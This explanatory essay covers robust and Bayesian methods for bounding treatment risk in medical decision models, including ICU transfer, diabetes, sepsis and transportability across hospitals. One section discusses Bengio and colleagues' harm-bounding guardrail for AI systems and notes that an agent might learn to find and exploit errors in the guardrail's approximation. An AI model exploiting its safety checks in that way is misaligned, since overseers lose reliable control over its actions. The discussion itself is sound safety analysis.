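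An early-warning system scored each patient every six hours. The researchers grouped the scores into ten levels, with 10 the most severe. At each step the agent can transfer the patient or wait. A patient who waits may move to another level, crash, recover or die. The reward is 250 for recovery on the ward, 190 for recovery after an early transfer, 160 for recovery after a crash, and 30 for death on the ward. The lower reward after a transfer represents the cost of the bed. Taken literally, these numbers make four unnecessary transfers worse than one death, although the researchers say the order of the rewards matters more than their exact values.

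They proved that, under conditions they checked on their data, the best policy transfers everyone at or above some level. With the estimated table, that level is 6, which covers 10.2% of patients. The robust policy starts at level 5 and covers 27.1%. They advise hospitals to transfer patients slightly more aggressively when the table is uncertain, but this change would make 2.7 times as many patients eligible for early transfer. The threshold is also sensitive to the reward. In one of their tests, lowering the reward for recovery after an early transfer from 190 to 185 changed the robust policy.

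They also proved that the robust threshold is never higher than the ordinary one. This result depends on which parts of the model are treated as uncertain, so it is not a medical finding. The worst case can change only what happens to patients who wait, so it makes waiting look more dangerous. The outcome of an early transfer is fixed, with a death risk of 0.09%, compared with 47.6% after a crash. If early transfer is riskier than 0.09%, the robust policy will do more harm than the ordinary one, because it transfers more patients.

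### How a tiny error becomes a large rise in mortality

The researchers then tested the worst tables from three uncertainty sets in a simulation of a whole hospital with limited intensive care beds. The first set is rectangular and follows the 95% confidence intervals for each row. The other two link the rows by writing each one as a fixed mixture of eight shared lists of probabilities, called factors. Changing a factor therefore changes every row that uses it. One linked set is narrow, with the smallest margin of error found in any row, and the other has margins estimated by simulation.

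| Uncertainty set | Rise in mortality over the estimated table, all thresholds | Worst-case mortality, threshold 5 | Worst-case bed occupancy, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, narrow | 18–23% | 5.11% | 74.0% |
| Linked, simulated margins | 40–50% | 5.83% | 76.7% |
| Row by row | 40–50% | 6.40% | 77.8% |

These increases are relative, so a 50% rise takes mortality from a little over 4% to about 6.4%. They are still surprisingly large for a dataset of this size, probably in large part because of the shape of the confidence intervals. Within a row, every next state gets the same margin of error, whether it is common or rare. At the healthiest level, this lets nature add 0.08 percentage points to the risk of death in each six-hour period. Patients who never entered intensive care stayed 81 hours on average, so the added risk comes to about 1.1 percentage points, compared with their mortality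 of only 2.5%. The L1 set in the running example has the same weakness.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also drew 20 tables at random from within the confidence intervals. None changed mortality by more than 8.8%, and more than half improved the results. The researchers conclude that random testing, the usual form of sensitivity analysis, is misleading because it misses the worst cases. It does mislead about how bad things could get, but the 20 tables also suggest that very little of the set is close to the worst case.

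A confidence set separates plausible tables from implausible ones, but it doesn't make the plausible ones equally probable. When all ten observed patients survive, a death risk of 25.9% is at the edge of the confidence interval, yet it makes that outcome 20 times less likely than a risk of 0 does. It is therefore a mistake to defend the worst case by arguing that tables inside the confidence intervals are as likely as the estimated one.

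### Does linking the rows help?

The row-by-row set gave some odd results, such as worst-case bed occupancy falling as the policy transferred more of the sickest patients. In the worst table, every level had its death probability at the upper limit and its recovery probability at the lower limit. Grand-Clément and colleagues consider such a coordinated error unlikely, and prefer the linked sets because factors such as genetics and medical history affect patients at every level.

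But common causes can produce this kind of coordinated error. If the early-warning score doesn't capture patients' frailty, the model could underestimate the risk of death at all ten levels. Whether linking the rows should make the worst case milder depends on what links them, and factorising the estimated table doesn't show which causes went unrecorded.

The experiment also can't show how much difference the linking made. The narrow set has smaller margins than the row-by-row set, so it would give a milder worst case even without linking. The researchers reply that the worst tables in all three sets are about equally far from the estimated table. However, the linked sets are centred on an approximation of that table, so part of the distance to their worst tables is approximation error. That error hardly affects the results, so the distance overstates how much harm the linked sets allow.

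The simulated margins are also questionable. Their formula, as printed, divides by the square root of the number of simulated tables (10,000), so a longer simulation would shrink the set without any new patients. With seven factors instead of eight, mortality rose by about 20% for this set instead of 40–50%.

Another way to link the rows is to restrict the worst case to a short list of complete tables. Each table might come from a different published study, so the worst case can't combine the worst row of one study with the worst row of another. *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021) studies planning with such a list. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that finding the best policy for one is intractable in general. The list also has to include a table close to the true dynamics, and a list or set based on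 one population can miss the dynamics of another altogether.

### The price of caution in diabetes treatment

Zhang and colleagues kept rectangularity but limited how much the worst case can alter each row of transition probabilities. They modelled type 2 diabetes in three-month steps, with ten states based on HbA1c, a blood test that measures average blood sugar. The agent decides when to start metformin, sulfonylurea (both tablets) and insulin. The reward is the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) before the first major complication or death, with a year in imperfect health counting as less than a full year. They estimated the transition probabilities, with 99% confidence intervals, from only 337 men and 272 women.

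Their limit is called an uncertainty budget and written Γ. Moving a probability to the end of its interval uses one unit, and moving it halfway uses half a unit. With Γ = 0, the table is fixed at its estimate. With Γ = 10, nature can use the full intervals, as long as the row still adds up to 1.

The ordinary policy gave women 65.74 QALYs under the estimated table and 64.47 under the worst one, both counted from birth. The most cautious policy gave 65.63 under the estimated table, which is 0.11 QALYs, or about 40 days, less. An intermediate budget offered a better trade-off, lowering the figure under the estimated table by 0.04 QALYs and raising the worst-case figure by 0.40. For men, the ordinary policy gave 62.53 QALYs under the estimated table and 61.70 under the worst one, and the most cautious policy gave 0.09 less under the estimated table.

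To see how realistic the worst case was, Zhang and colleagues evaluated each policy on 1,000 random tables. Even the worst result was much better than the theoretical worst case. Based on their plots, the standard deviation across tables was at most about 0.06 QALYs for men and 0.10 for women, which puts the ordinary policy's theoretical worst case at least a dozen standard deviations below its usual result. They concluded that planning for the theoretical worst case may be too conservative for some decision makers. However, the random tables reflect only sampling error, not errors from missing causes or a different population.

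The robust policy started insulin much earlier. As with early transfer to intensive care, the model exempts insulin from worst-case transitions, because doctors are assumed to be able to adjust it to keep blood sugar under control. The uncertain HbA1c transitions therefore stop mattering once a patient starts insulin. In both studies the robust policy looks more aggressive to a doctor, because worst-case planning favours whichever treatment the modeller assumed to be predictable.

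### Bounding the whole stay instead of each row

A Bayesian can avoid the pile-up of worst rows by asking about the total risk directly. Delage and Mannor proposed this in 2010 as the percentile criterion. For each policy, the agent finds the value *y* that the policy achieves with a chosen posterior probability, such as 95%:

choose the policy π and value *y* that maximise *y*, subject to P(V(π) ≥ y) ≥ 0.95

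The probability is over complete tables drawn from the posterior, so an unlucky draw in one row can offset a lucky one in another. For one fixed policy, sampling tables is enough to find this value. Finding the best policy is much harder because the problem can no longer be solved row by row, and Delage and Mannor had to use approximations when the transitions were uncertain.

In a 2019 paper on Bayesian ambiguity sets, Petrik and Russel kept the robust recursion but used the posterior to build smaller sets. They observed that the worst value in the set only has to be at or below the true value with 95% probability, which doesn't require the set to contain the true row with that probability. When death is the only bad outcome and the agent looks one decision ahead, the set needs to guard against errors in just one direction, and the worst-case risk falls from 48.9% to 22.1%. Over a longer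 stay, the agent doesn't know in advance how good each next state is, so the set must be larger to cover a range of possible values.

*Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* drops the sets altogether. Its recursion replaces the worst row with a quantile of the posterior:

V(s) = max_a { r(s, a) + γ q_α(Σ p(s′) V(s′)) }

Here q_α is the α-quantile of the posterior distribution of expected future reward. A low α makes the agent pessimistic about treatments with few records, and this pessimism shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

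The table compares these methods on the running example and on the patient who passes through ten states. The L1 sets have 95% confidence for each row separately.

| Method | Death at the next decision, 10 survivors | Death before improving, 10 survivors | Death within ten states, 100 survivors in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 7.7% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Percentile criterion, 95% | 22.1% | 31.2% | 14.3% |
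| Quantile recursion, α = 0.05 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 25.5% |
| Robust recursion, L1 sets | 48.9% | 69.9% | 81.4% |

The quantile recursion matches the percentile criterion when only one row is uncertain. With ten uncertain rows, it takes a low quantile in each, which reintroduces the exaggeration caused by rectangularity but not the extra looseness of the L1 sets.

The 2026 paper is about agents that learn while acting, and its algorithm gradually raises α to encourage the agent to try unfamiliar actions. Raising α this way would be dangerous with patients. At α = 0.95, a treatment given to ten patients, all of whom survived, gets an estimated death risk of 0.4%, so the agent would favour it largely because few patients have had it.

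### When caution does harm

Worst-case planning can also lead an agent to withhold a good treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients in some state received the usual treatment and 400 of them died, while ten received a rare treatment and all survived. With L1 sets and three outcomes, the worst-case death risk is 44.9% for the usual treatment and 48.9% for the rare one, so the robust agent chooses the usual treatment. But if the rare treatment's true risk were 40%, all ten patients would survive only 0.6% of the time. The rare treatment's posterior mean risk is 7.7%, so by that estimate the agent's choice would lead to about 32 more deaths per hundred patients.

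The agent adds 49 percentage points to one risk and only five to the other, which is the distortion Winkler and colleagues warned about. Exact bounds would prevent the mistake in this example, but any method that compares upper bounds favours treatments with more records. The effect is also large when the risks are lower. If 50 of the 1,000 patients had died, the agent with L1 sets would need 245 consecutive survivors before choosing the rare treatment, while an agent comparing posterior means would need 17.

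Caution for one patient can also harm another. In Grand-Clément and colleagues' simulation, when a patient crashes and intensive care is full, the hospital sends the patient closest to finishing treatment back to the ward. Patients discharged early this way have an 18.1% chance of needing intensive care again, compared with 15.8% for patients admitted directly to intensive care and discharged normally. The model used to find the robust policy represents one patient at a time, so it accounts for this harm only by giving transfers a lower reward.

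The researchers also considered a hospital that wants average bed occupancy to stay at or below 72%. Using the estimated table, it would start transfers at level 5, but occupancy would then reach 74.0% in the worst case of the narrow linked set. To stay within the limit even in that case, it would have to start at level 6. Worst-case planning therefore lowers the share of patients transferred from 27.1% to 10.2% when the aim is to protect the supply of beds, whereas it raises that share from 10.2% to 27.1% when the aim is to protect a single patient. Judging by the researchers' sensitivity analysis, starting at level 6 instead of level 5 raises worst-case mortality by about half a percentage point.

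## The Bayesian harm bound: trusting the most cautious plausible theory

Robust MDP methods plan a whole policy against the worst table in a confidence set. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to one action at a time and use a posterior to decide which theories to consider. They want a guardrail for powerful AI systems, a program that checks each action just before the system takes it. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible gives it too high a probability of harm.

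A theory here is a full account of how the data arise, including the probability of harm after each action. For the woman in intensive care, it could be a complete transition table or just one number, the risk of death if she is given the vasopressor. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can overrule the member who is right. Following the most cautious member avoids this, but it lets a far-fetched theory block every action. The guardrail therefore first drops the theories that fit the data badly.

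### Two theories about the vasopressor

Suppose the modeller considers only two theories. Under the first, the vasopressor kills 2% of patients in the woman's state at a single decision, and under the second it kills 10%. Their prior weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Ten patients all survive with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, under the first theory and 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, under the second. After the ten survivors, the posterior weight of the second theory is

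0.1 × 0.349 / (0.1 × 0.349 + 0.9 × 0.817) = 4.5%

The posterior mean risk is 0.955 × 2% + 0.045 × 10%, or about 2.4%. The cautious bound is 10% as long as the second theory counts as plausible. If the hospital's limit is 5%, an agent that uses the mean gives the drug, while the guardrail, which uses the cautious bound, blocks it.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The second theory ranks last, so the combined weight is 1 and the theory stays plausible as long as its own weight is at least α.

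Let δ be the tolerated probability of failure. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the cautious bound, for any action and after any number of observations. For the bound to hold with 95% probability if the 10% theory is true, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 (the theory's prior weight), or 0.5%. With α at 0.49%, the 10% theory drops out after 37 consecutive survivors, and the bound falls from 10% to 2%. If the true risk were 10%, 37 patients in a row would survive only 2.0% of the time.

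### Why the true theory seldom drops out

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. Suppose the 10% theory is true, so W starts at 10. If the next patient survives, which happens with probability 0.9, W rises to 10.8. If the patient dies, W falls to 2.8. The average is 0.9 × 10.8 + 0.1 × 2.8, which is exactly 10.

After each outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m/p, where p is the probability the true theory gave that outcome and m is the average probability across all theories, weighted by the posterior. To average m/p over the possible outcomes, we weight each value by its probability p. This cancels the p's and leaves the sum of the m's, which is 1. So W can rise or fall, but it doesn't rise on average.

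Ville's inequality, from 1939, applies to any quantity that is never negative and never rises on average. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. For example, a gambler who starts with 10 coins and plays only fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 200. Here W reaches 200 only if the weight of the true theory falls to 0.5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that the guardrail never drops the true theory.

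The cautious bound's guarantee covers every number of patients at once, while the confidence bound of 25.9% is valid only for a number fixed in advance. A hospital can therefore check the cautious bound as often as it wants, but if it recalculates a confidence bound after every patient and stops when it likes the answer, it will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

The proof also doesn't require independent patients or unchanging dynamics, only that some theory on the list gives the right probabilities for the whole sequence. It therefore allows for an agent whose treatments change as it learns. It also offers some protection against population shift. Suppose both theories give a risk of 2% in the unit that supplied the records, but one gives 10% in the woman's unit. The records then change both weights by the same factor, so the bound for her stays at 10% however many patients the first unit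 adds. This is the right behaviour, but it depends on the modeller having thought to include the second theory.

### The simpler rule for independent data

For independent patients from one unchanging population, Bengio and colleagues prove a second result that needs no α. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its probability of harm, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound.

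The proof starts from a theorem by Doob. If the list of theories is countable, no two are identical, and the true one has a positive prior weight, then the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1. From some point on, it therefore has the highest weight. A theory with a lower risk than the true one then also has a lower weight, so the product of its weight and risk is smaller and the rule can't choose it.

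The weakness is that the theorem's guarantee holds only "from some point on", and the theorem doesn't give the number of patients needed to get there. After ten patients survive, the products are 1.9% for the first theory and 0.45% for the second. The rule therefore picks the first theory and gives a bound of 2%, which is far too low if the true risk is 10%. If the eleventh patient died, the rule would switch to the second theory.

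A version of the product rule for dependent data divides the largest product by δ times the prior weight of the true theory. In this example that gives a bound of 382%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend using the set of plausible theories instead.

### When the true theory is missing

Suppose the vasopressor's true risk is 25%. There is a 5.6% chance that ten patients all survive, and the cautious bound is then 10%. More data won't correct the bound. Both theories are wrong, but the 10% theory fits the deaths better, so the posterior moves to it as patients die. After 1,000 patients and about 250 deaths, the bound is still 10%, far below the observed death rate of about 25%.

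Both theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list and has nonzero prior weight. A true risk between those of the two theories breaks this assumption too. If it is 4%, the records fit the 2% theory better than the 10% theory, and with enough patients the bound falls to 2%, half the true risk. If it is very close to 5%, both theories fit about equally badly and the posterior may not settle. Bengio and colleagues give a similar example in which a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior weight say it is biased, by equal amounts in opposite directions. The posterior then swings infinitely often between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

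They note that when the data are independent and the true theory is not on the list, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which measures how well a theory predicts the data. This is somewhat reassuring for prediction, but in the 4% case the closest theory is the one that understates the risk.

A longer list of theories makes realizability more believable but loosens the bound. If the modeller gives equal weight to 101 theories, with death risks of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/101, or about 0.05%. After ten survivors, the cautious bound is 41%, compared with a confidence bound of 25.9%. Ruling out a risk of 5% takes 144 consecutive survivors instead of 59. Part of this extra caution is needed for the bound to hold after every patient at once.

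A Dirichlet prior covers every possible row but gives no single row positive probability, so neither theorem applies directly. Results for uncountable sets of theories exist, but they need extra conditions.

The problem of a long list is much worse for a whole transition table. With two equally likely versions of each of the AI Clinician's 18,750 rows, there would be 2^18,750 theories, and α would have to be smaller than one divided by a number with more than 5,600 digits. If the other rows were already well known, the 10% version of the woman's row would stay plausible until about 153,000 consecutive patients had survived. Treating each row separately avoids this, but adding up the bounds over a whole stay then exaggerates the risk, as in robust planning.

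*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a more basic objection, that checking realizability is circular. Confirming that the list contains the true theory requires already knowing that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The source has little authority, since it is an unsigned draft that LessWrong, a discussion site, automatically rejected under its rule against AI-written work.

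This objection seems overstated for a single death risk, because neighboring theories among the 101 are at most a percentage point apart. It is stronger when the theories must describe a whole patient. In the earlier example of sturdy and frail patients, doctors gave the drug only to the sturdy ones, and the records didn't show who was frail. If every theory assumes that recorded and future patients in the same state face the same risk, the true theory isn't on the list, and a finer grid of death risks would not add it.

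### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated game, not on patients. An agent chooses one of ten slot machines on each of up to 25 turns. Each machine has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. Each reward varies randomly around the number of paying features the machine has. If any single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent prefers high rewards, so the machines it favors are also the most likely to explode.

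The hidden list is one of 1,024 possibilities, all equally likely at the start, so realizability holds by design and the posterior can be calculated exactly. The researchers ran 10,000 games for different risk limits and compared four guardrails: the plausible set, the product rule, the posterior mean, and a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true theory.

The plausible-set guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail seldom blocked anything and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the posterior mean, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The product rule was about as conservative as the plausible set with a low α, even though the data weren't independent.

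These results make the theorem hard to recommend as a practical tool. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.005%, and there is no guarantee above about 0.1%. The theorem therefore probably doesn't cover the settings that let the agent play normally. In a separate test with large values of α, the bound was, on average, above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. That average is misleading because the bound was usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%.

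Even the cheating guardrail allowed many deaths when the limit was 10% per action because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, taking 25 such risks gives a 93% chance of dying. If the guardrail refuses every action, the game ends. In a hospital, withholding a drug from a patient in septic shock is also risky, so the guardrail would have to compare that risk with the drug's.

### Where the posterior would come from

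The "Bayesian oracle" in the paper's title is a system that supplies the posterior and each theory's probability of harm. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) reproduces Bengio's blog post about the work. In its introduction, one of the paper's co-authors agrees that obtaining the oracle is probably the hard part and describes the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

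The paper leaves substantial problems open. A neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and its errors could make a dangerous action look safe. The agent might learn to find those errors. The guardrail also has to search for the most cautious plausible theory before every action. Full theories of the world are too large for this search, so the researchers suggest using partial explanations of what could go wrong.

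Bengio's post argues that such a system could become safer with more computing power, because its estimates would move closer to the exact posterior even without more data. This is an advantage for a large AI system, but it doesn't help in the ten-patient example, where the exact posterior takes one line of arithmetic and the gap between 2.4% and 10% comes from having only ten records.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research programme, makes this limit explicit. It defines safety relative to the posterior and excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data. A system that estimated the vasopressor's risk at 2.4% would meet the paper's standard of honesty even if the drug killed a quarter of patients. The paper argues that a system trained to approximate the posterior is unlikely to develop goals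 of its own and mislead its users. Its guardrail compares the predicted harm of an answer with that of withholding it, which suits medicine better than a fixed threshold.

### Harm that the tables don't determine

So far harm has meant death, which a hospital can count. But a doctor who changes a patient's treatment often wants to know whether the change itself will hurt the patient, and even an exact transition table isn't enough to determine that.

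Suppose fluid kills 5 of every 100 patients in the woman's state and the vasopressor kills 4. Switching everyone from fluid to the vasopressor prevents one death overall, but this could happen in very different ways:

| Patients per hundred | Same people vulnerable to both | Different people vulnerable to each |
|---|---|---|
| Die with either treatment | 4 | 0 |
| Saved by the switch | 1 | 5 |
| Killed by the switch | 0 | 4 |
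| Survive with either treatment | 95 | 91 |

Both columns have the same death rates, so they produce the same transition table. A randomised trial can't distinguish them, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. If the death rate is *m* under the new treatment and *k* under the old one, the share of patients harmed by the switch can be anything from *m* − *k* (or 0, if that is negative) to the smaller of *m* and 1 − *k*. Here the range is 0 to 4%.

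If only the total number of deaths matters, the vasopressor is better in both columns. But the difference between the columns matters to the four people in the second who would have lived with fluid, and to anyone deciding what research to do next. A test that showed in advance which treatment each patient needed could prevent every death in the second column, while in the first, four patients die with either treatment.

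The Bayesian harm bound can't settle the question either. Two theories that match the two columns predict the same records, so their relative weights never change. If the guardrail defines harm as death caused by the switch, its bound stays at 4% or higher as long as the second column's theory counts as plausible. Bengio and colleagues describe a related case in which one theory predicts harm, another predicts only *recorded* harm, and the two stay equally well supported until the recording fails.

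### Bounds on individual harm

Qi and Xiong (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, ask how much a model of patients' progress can narrow this range. In their set-up, each of two initial treatments leads to one of several intermediate states, after which everyone receives the same care. They assume that the later outcome depends on the first treatment only through the intermediate state, and that the states a patient would reach are independent of how the patient would respond in each state.

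Suppose each treatment sends a third of patients to each of three states, and half the patients in every state die. Half of all patients then die under either treatment. Based on those totals alone, the switch could harm anywhere from none of the patients to half of them. Accounting for the intermediate states lowers the maximum to a third. The switch could harm half the patients only if it changed every patient's outcome. But with three states and only two outcomes, at least two states lead to the same outcome for any given patient. Under the independence assumption, at least a third of patients will therefore have the same outcome with either treatment. The other two thirds can divide equally into patients the switch saves and patients it kills.

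At the other extreme, each patient's outcome might be the same in all three states, and then the switch would harm nobody. Two simulators could therefore agree on every transition and death rate, yet one would imply that the switch harms a third of patients and the other that it harms nobody.

Qi and Xiong derive an exact formula for up to three intermediate states. With four, the same formula can be too high: in one of their examples it gives 35% when the true maximum is 30%. They also calculate how quickly the improvement disappears when the assumptions fail. Let ρ measure the dependence between the two stages, which could come from lasting frailty, and let δ (unrelated to the earlier one) limit how often the first treatment directly changes a patient's later response. In the three-state example, the maximum harm is

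min(1/2, 1/3 + (ρ + δ)/2)

When both are 0.05, the maximum is 38.3%. It returns to 50% once their sum reaches one third. Hospital records generally aren't enough to determine either value, so someone has to choose them.

Estimating the extra probabilities can also widen the interval when there are few observations. In six simulated settings, Qi and Xiong compared their interval with one based only on the two death rates, using the same number of observations for each. The simpler interval was narrower on average in all six settings with 500 observations, but theirs was narrower in five with 50,000.

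Their tests on two public medical simulators were mostly negative. In the first, EpiCare, patients' characteristics persist between visits, so one might expect the two stages to be linked. But in 60 such cases, each with about a million simulated patients, the estimated dependence never exceeded 0.0002, and the data were compatible with none. This is only limited reassurance, because the outcome was a rare adverse event and the lasting differences between simulated patients may be milder than the differences in frailty between real ones.

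The second was a widely used sepsis simulator. Its states record which treatments are active, so patients on different initial treatments never reach the same state unless their episode has ended. Qi and Xiong show that, in that case, requiring one consistent pattern of responses across states gains nothing over comparing the states two at a time. They found a gain in EpiCare only after altering its transitions, and it was at most 11.3 percentage points. Theirs is a workshop paper, and they say that AI tools assisted with the proofs and that independent review is still needed.

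### What would have happened to this patient?

After a death, a hospital may ask the narrower question of whether this patient would have survived with a different treatment. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, bound the answer, allowing for both errors in the transition table and the different causal models that fit it.

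Suppose a patient in the woman's state received fluid and died. With fluid, 70% of such patients improve, 25% stay the same and 5% die. With the vasopressor, the figures are 75%, 21% and 4%. Even if these numbers are exact, the probability that the patient would also have died with the vasopressor could be anything from 4% to 80%. The upper limit is 80% because, out of every 100 such patients, five would die with fluid and four with the vasopressor, so at most four of the five would die with either treatment.

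Without an assumption that Lally and colleagues call counterfactual monotonicity, the lower limit would be 0. Under this assumption, seeing an outcome can't make the same outcome less likely under another treatment. They also assume counterfactual stability, which restricts when a different treatment can change the observed outcome. They report that without the two assumptions, the bounds tend to be loose or even run from 0 to 1. The assumptions seem reasonable, but no one can confirm them from the records.

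Statistical uncertainty widens the range further. If the vasopressor's death risk is estimated from only ten survivors, the true risk could easily be above 5%. The upper limit is then 100% and the lower limit is close to 0%, so the hospital can learn practically nothing about this patient from the records.

Lally and colleagues combine such bounds over a whole stay to find the fewest decisions that would have had to change to guarantee a given expected reward, even in the worst compatible model. They tested the method on 100 recorded paths in each of several simulated problems, including sepsis. In one navigation game, the true value of a policy was 333. The bounds averaged 183 to 398 with 10,000 simulated records and 241 to 389 with a million. With the exact transition table they were still 249 to 387, so nearly all the remaining width came from not knowing the causal model.

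Many earlier studies avoid this width by assuming a single causal model, Gumbel-max. When Lally and colleagues evaluated the resulting policies under the other models compatible with the same table, they did worse than the robust method's policies. In the game Frozen Lake, their average worst-case value was −4.8, compared with 34.6 for the robust method. The researchers left sepsis out of this comparison because the Gumbel-max calculation was too slow. The robust method assumes that the modeller knows which transitions are possible and that no unrecorded cause influenced both treatment and outcome.

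## Moving a sepsis policy to the emergency department, and why pooled counts mislead

All of the AI Clinician's records came from intensive care, but many septic patients get their first fluids, and sometimes their first vasopressor, in an emergency department. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked whether emergency data are adequate for this kind of model, using the AI Clinician as their test case. Matthieu Komorowski, first author of the 2018 paper, took part. The AI Clinician's final test used other intensive care units, so it offered no evidence about emergency patients, although Nauka and colleagues describe the model as validated.

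Their title reports challenges, several of which are predictable from the model's design. An hour after a patient arrives, the laboratory may have returned few of the blood tests the model uses, and doctors may make their most important decisions before the first four-hour step is over. The clustering also assigns every patient to the nearest of 750 centres, however far away, so a patient unlike anyone in the original data still gets a state and a recommendation, with no indication that the fit is poor.

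The original records also leave out emergency patients who recovered after some fluid and never needed intensive care. A patient with low blood pressure in intensive care has usually already had fluid that didn't work well enough, while one with the same blood pressure who has just arrived at the hospital may have had none. If the state doesn't include earlier fluid, the agent treats these two patients alike and may underestimate how much fluid would help the new arrival.

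### Who arrives, what staff measure, and how patients respond

Sites can differ in which patients arrive, what staff measure, and how patients respond to treatment. If the states are detailed enough to separate patients who respond differently, only a difference in response changes the true transition table. Real states are coarser, so differences in arrivals and measurement can also change the table the agent estimates.

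Suppose one state contains both mild and severe cases, and at every hospital the vasopressor is followed by death in 1% of the mild cases and 11% of the severe ones. At site A, 10% of the patients in this state are severe, so the death risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%, or 2%. At site B, 90% are severe and the risk is 10%. The death probabilities in the two sites' estimated rows differ fivefold, even though patients of the same severity do equally well at both sites.

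Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, found a real difference of this kind between hospitals on two continents. Septic shock affected 31.3% of patients at a Dutch university hospital and 23.3% of those in MIMIC-III. The paper also describes problems with the predictors and the definition of the outcome.

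Missing measurements can put patients in the wrong state. Suppose 40 of 100 emergency patients have high lactate, which carries a 10% risk of death, and the other 60 have normal lactate and a 2% risk. Staff have measured lactate in only half of each group, and the software fills in a normal value for the rest. The "normal lactate" state then contains all 60 patients with normal lactate and 20 with high lactate. The imported table gives a risk of 2% for this state, but the true average risk of the patients in it is 4%.

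Researchers who move a model to another hospital often have to change it. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) took a sepsis model from the American database MIMIC-IV to Amsterdam, where the records lacked two clotting tests, carbon dioxide and a score for other illnesses. The researchers trained a second reward model on the variables in both databases and applied it unchanged to 4,404 Amsterdam patients. Because they retrained the treatment policies on the Amsterdam data, the study tests whether the method works at a second hospital, but not whether a policy learned at the first is safe there.

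Patients may respond differently because their infections have different causes or because the care they receive alongside the treatment differs. A vasopressor is probably more dangerous where one nurse watches many patients than where every patient has continuous blood pressure monitoring. A model that records only the dose would attribute the extra deaths to the drug.

### A tight bound around the wrong number

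Suppose site A supplies records of 900 patients who were in the same state as the woman and received the vasopressor, and 18 (2%) of them died. Site B supplies records of 100 such patients, and 10 (10%) of them died. The pooled row has 28 deaths among 1,000 patients. With the prior from the running example, the posterior mean death risk is 29/1,003, or 2.9%, and the 95% credible bound is 3.8%. The 95% confidence bound is also 3.8%.

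If the woman is at site B and the recorded death rates are the true ones, her risk is 10%. The pooled posterior puts the probability of a risk that high at less than one in a quadrillion.

The arithmetic is correct, but pooling treats everyone in the row as having the same risk. The pooled rate of 2.8% describes a patient drawn at random from the combined records, not a patient at either site. It also depends on how many records each site sent. With 500 patients from each, the pooled rate would be 6%, even though the risk at each site would be the same as before.

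Collecting more data in the same proportions makes the bounds worse for site B:

| Pooled patients, 90% from site A | Posterior mean | 95% credible bound | Cantelli 95% bound | Worst case in the L1 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.8% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% |

Every figure is below 10%. After ten survivors, the L1 set was wide enough to include a risk of 48.9%, but with 1,000 pooled patients even its worst case is too low for site B. The set allows for sampling error, but the error here comes from combining two populations. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends basing such sets on observed or clinically plausible changes, because a worst case that leaves out the actual shift is falsely reassuring.

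Site B's 100 records give a mean risk of 10.7% and a credible bound of 16.1%. The probability that the risk is below 6.2% is only 5%, so even this small sample contradicts the pooled bound. Pooling hides the conflict because it removes the site labels. Using only B's records avoids the problem but ignores whatever A's patients have in common with B's. A prior that gives A's records partial weight is a compromise.

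Pooling can also make the agent choose the wrong treatment. Suppose the death risk with fluid is 3% at A and 6% at B, and each site supplies half the fluid records. The pooled risk is then 4.5% for fluid and 2.8% for the vasopressor, so the agent picks the vasopressor at both sites. This is the better choice at A, but it causes four extra deaths per hundred patients at B.

### Reweighting the patients

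If two sites differ only in their mix of patients, and the records identify the relevant groups, reweighting can correct the estimate. *Transfer Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) studies how to use knowledge from one population to learn treatment rules for another under this kind of difference, which statisticians call covariate shift. It uses data on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and another American database, eICU-CRD.

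In the example of mild and severe cases, each severe patient from site A would get a weight of 9 and each mild patient a weight of 1/9. This gives A's records the same mix as B's, and the weighted death rate is 10%, as it should be. But the estimate is less precise, because only 90 of A's 900 patients were severe. The effective sample size drops from 900 to about 111.

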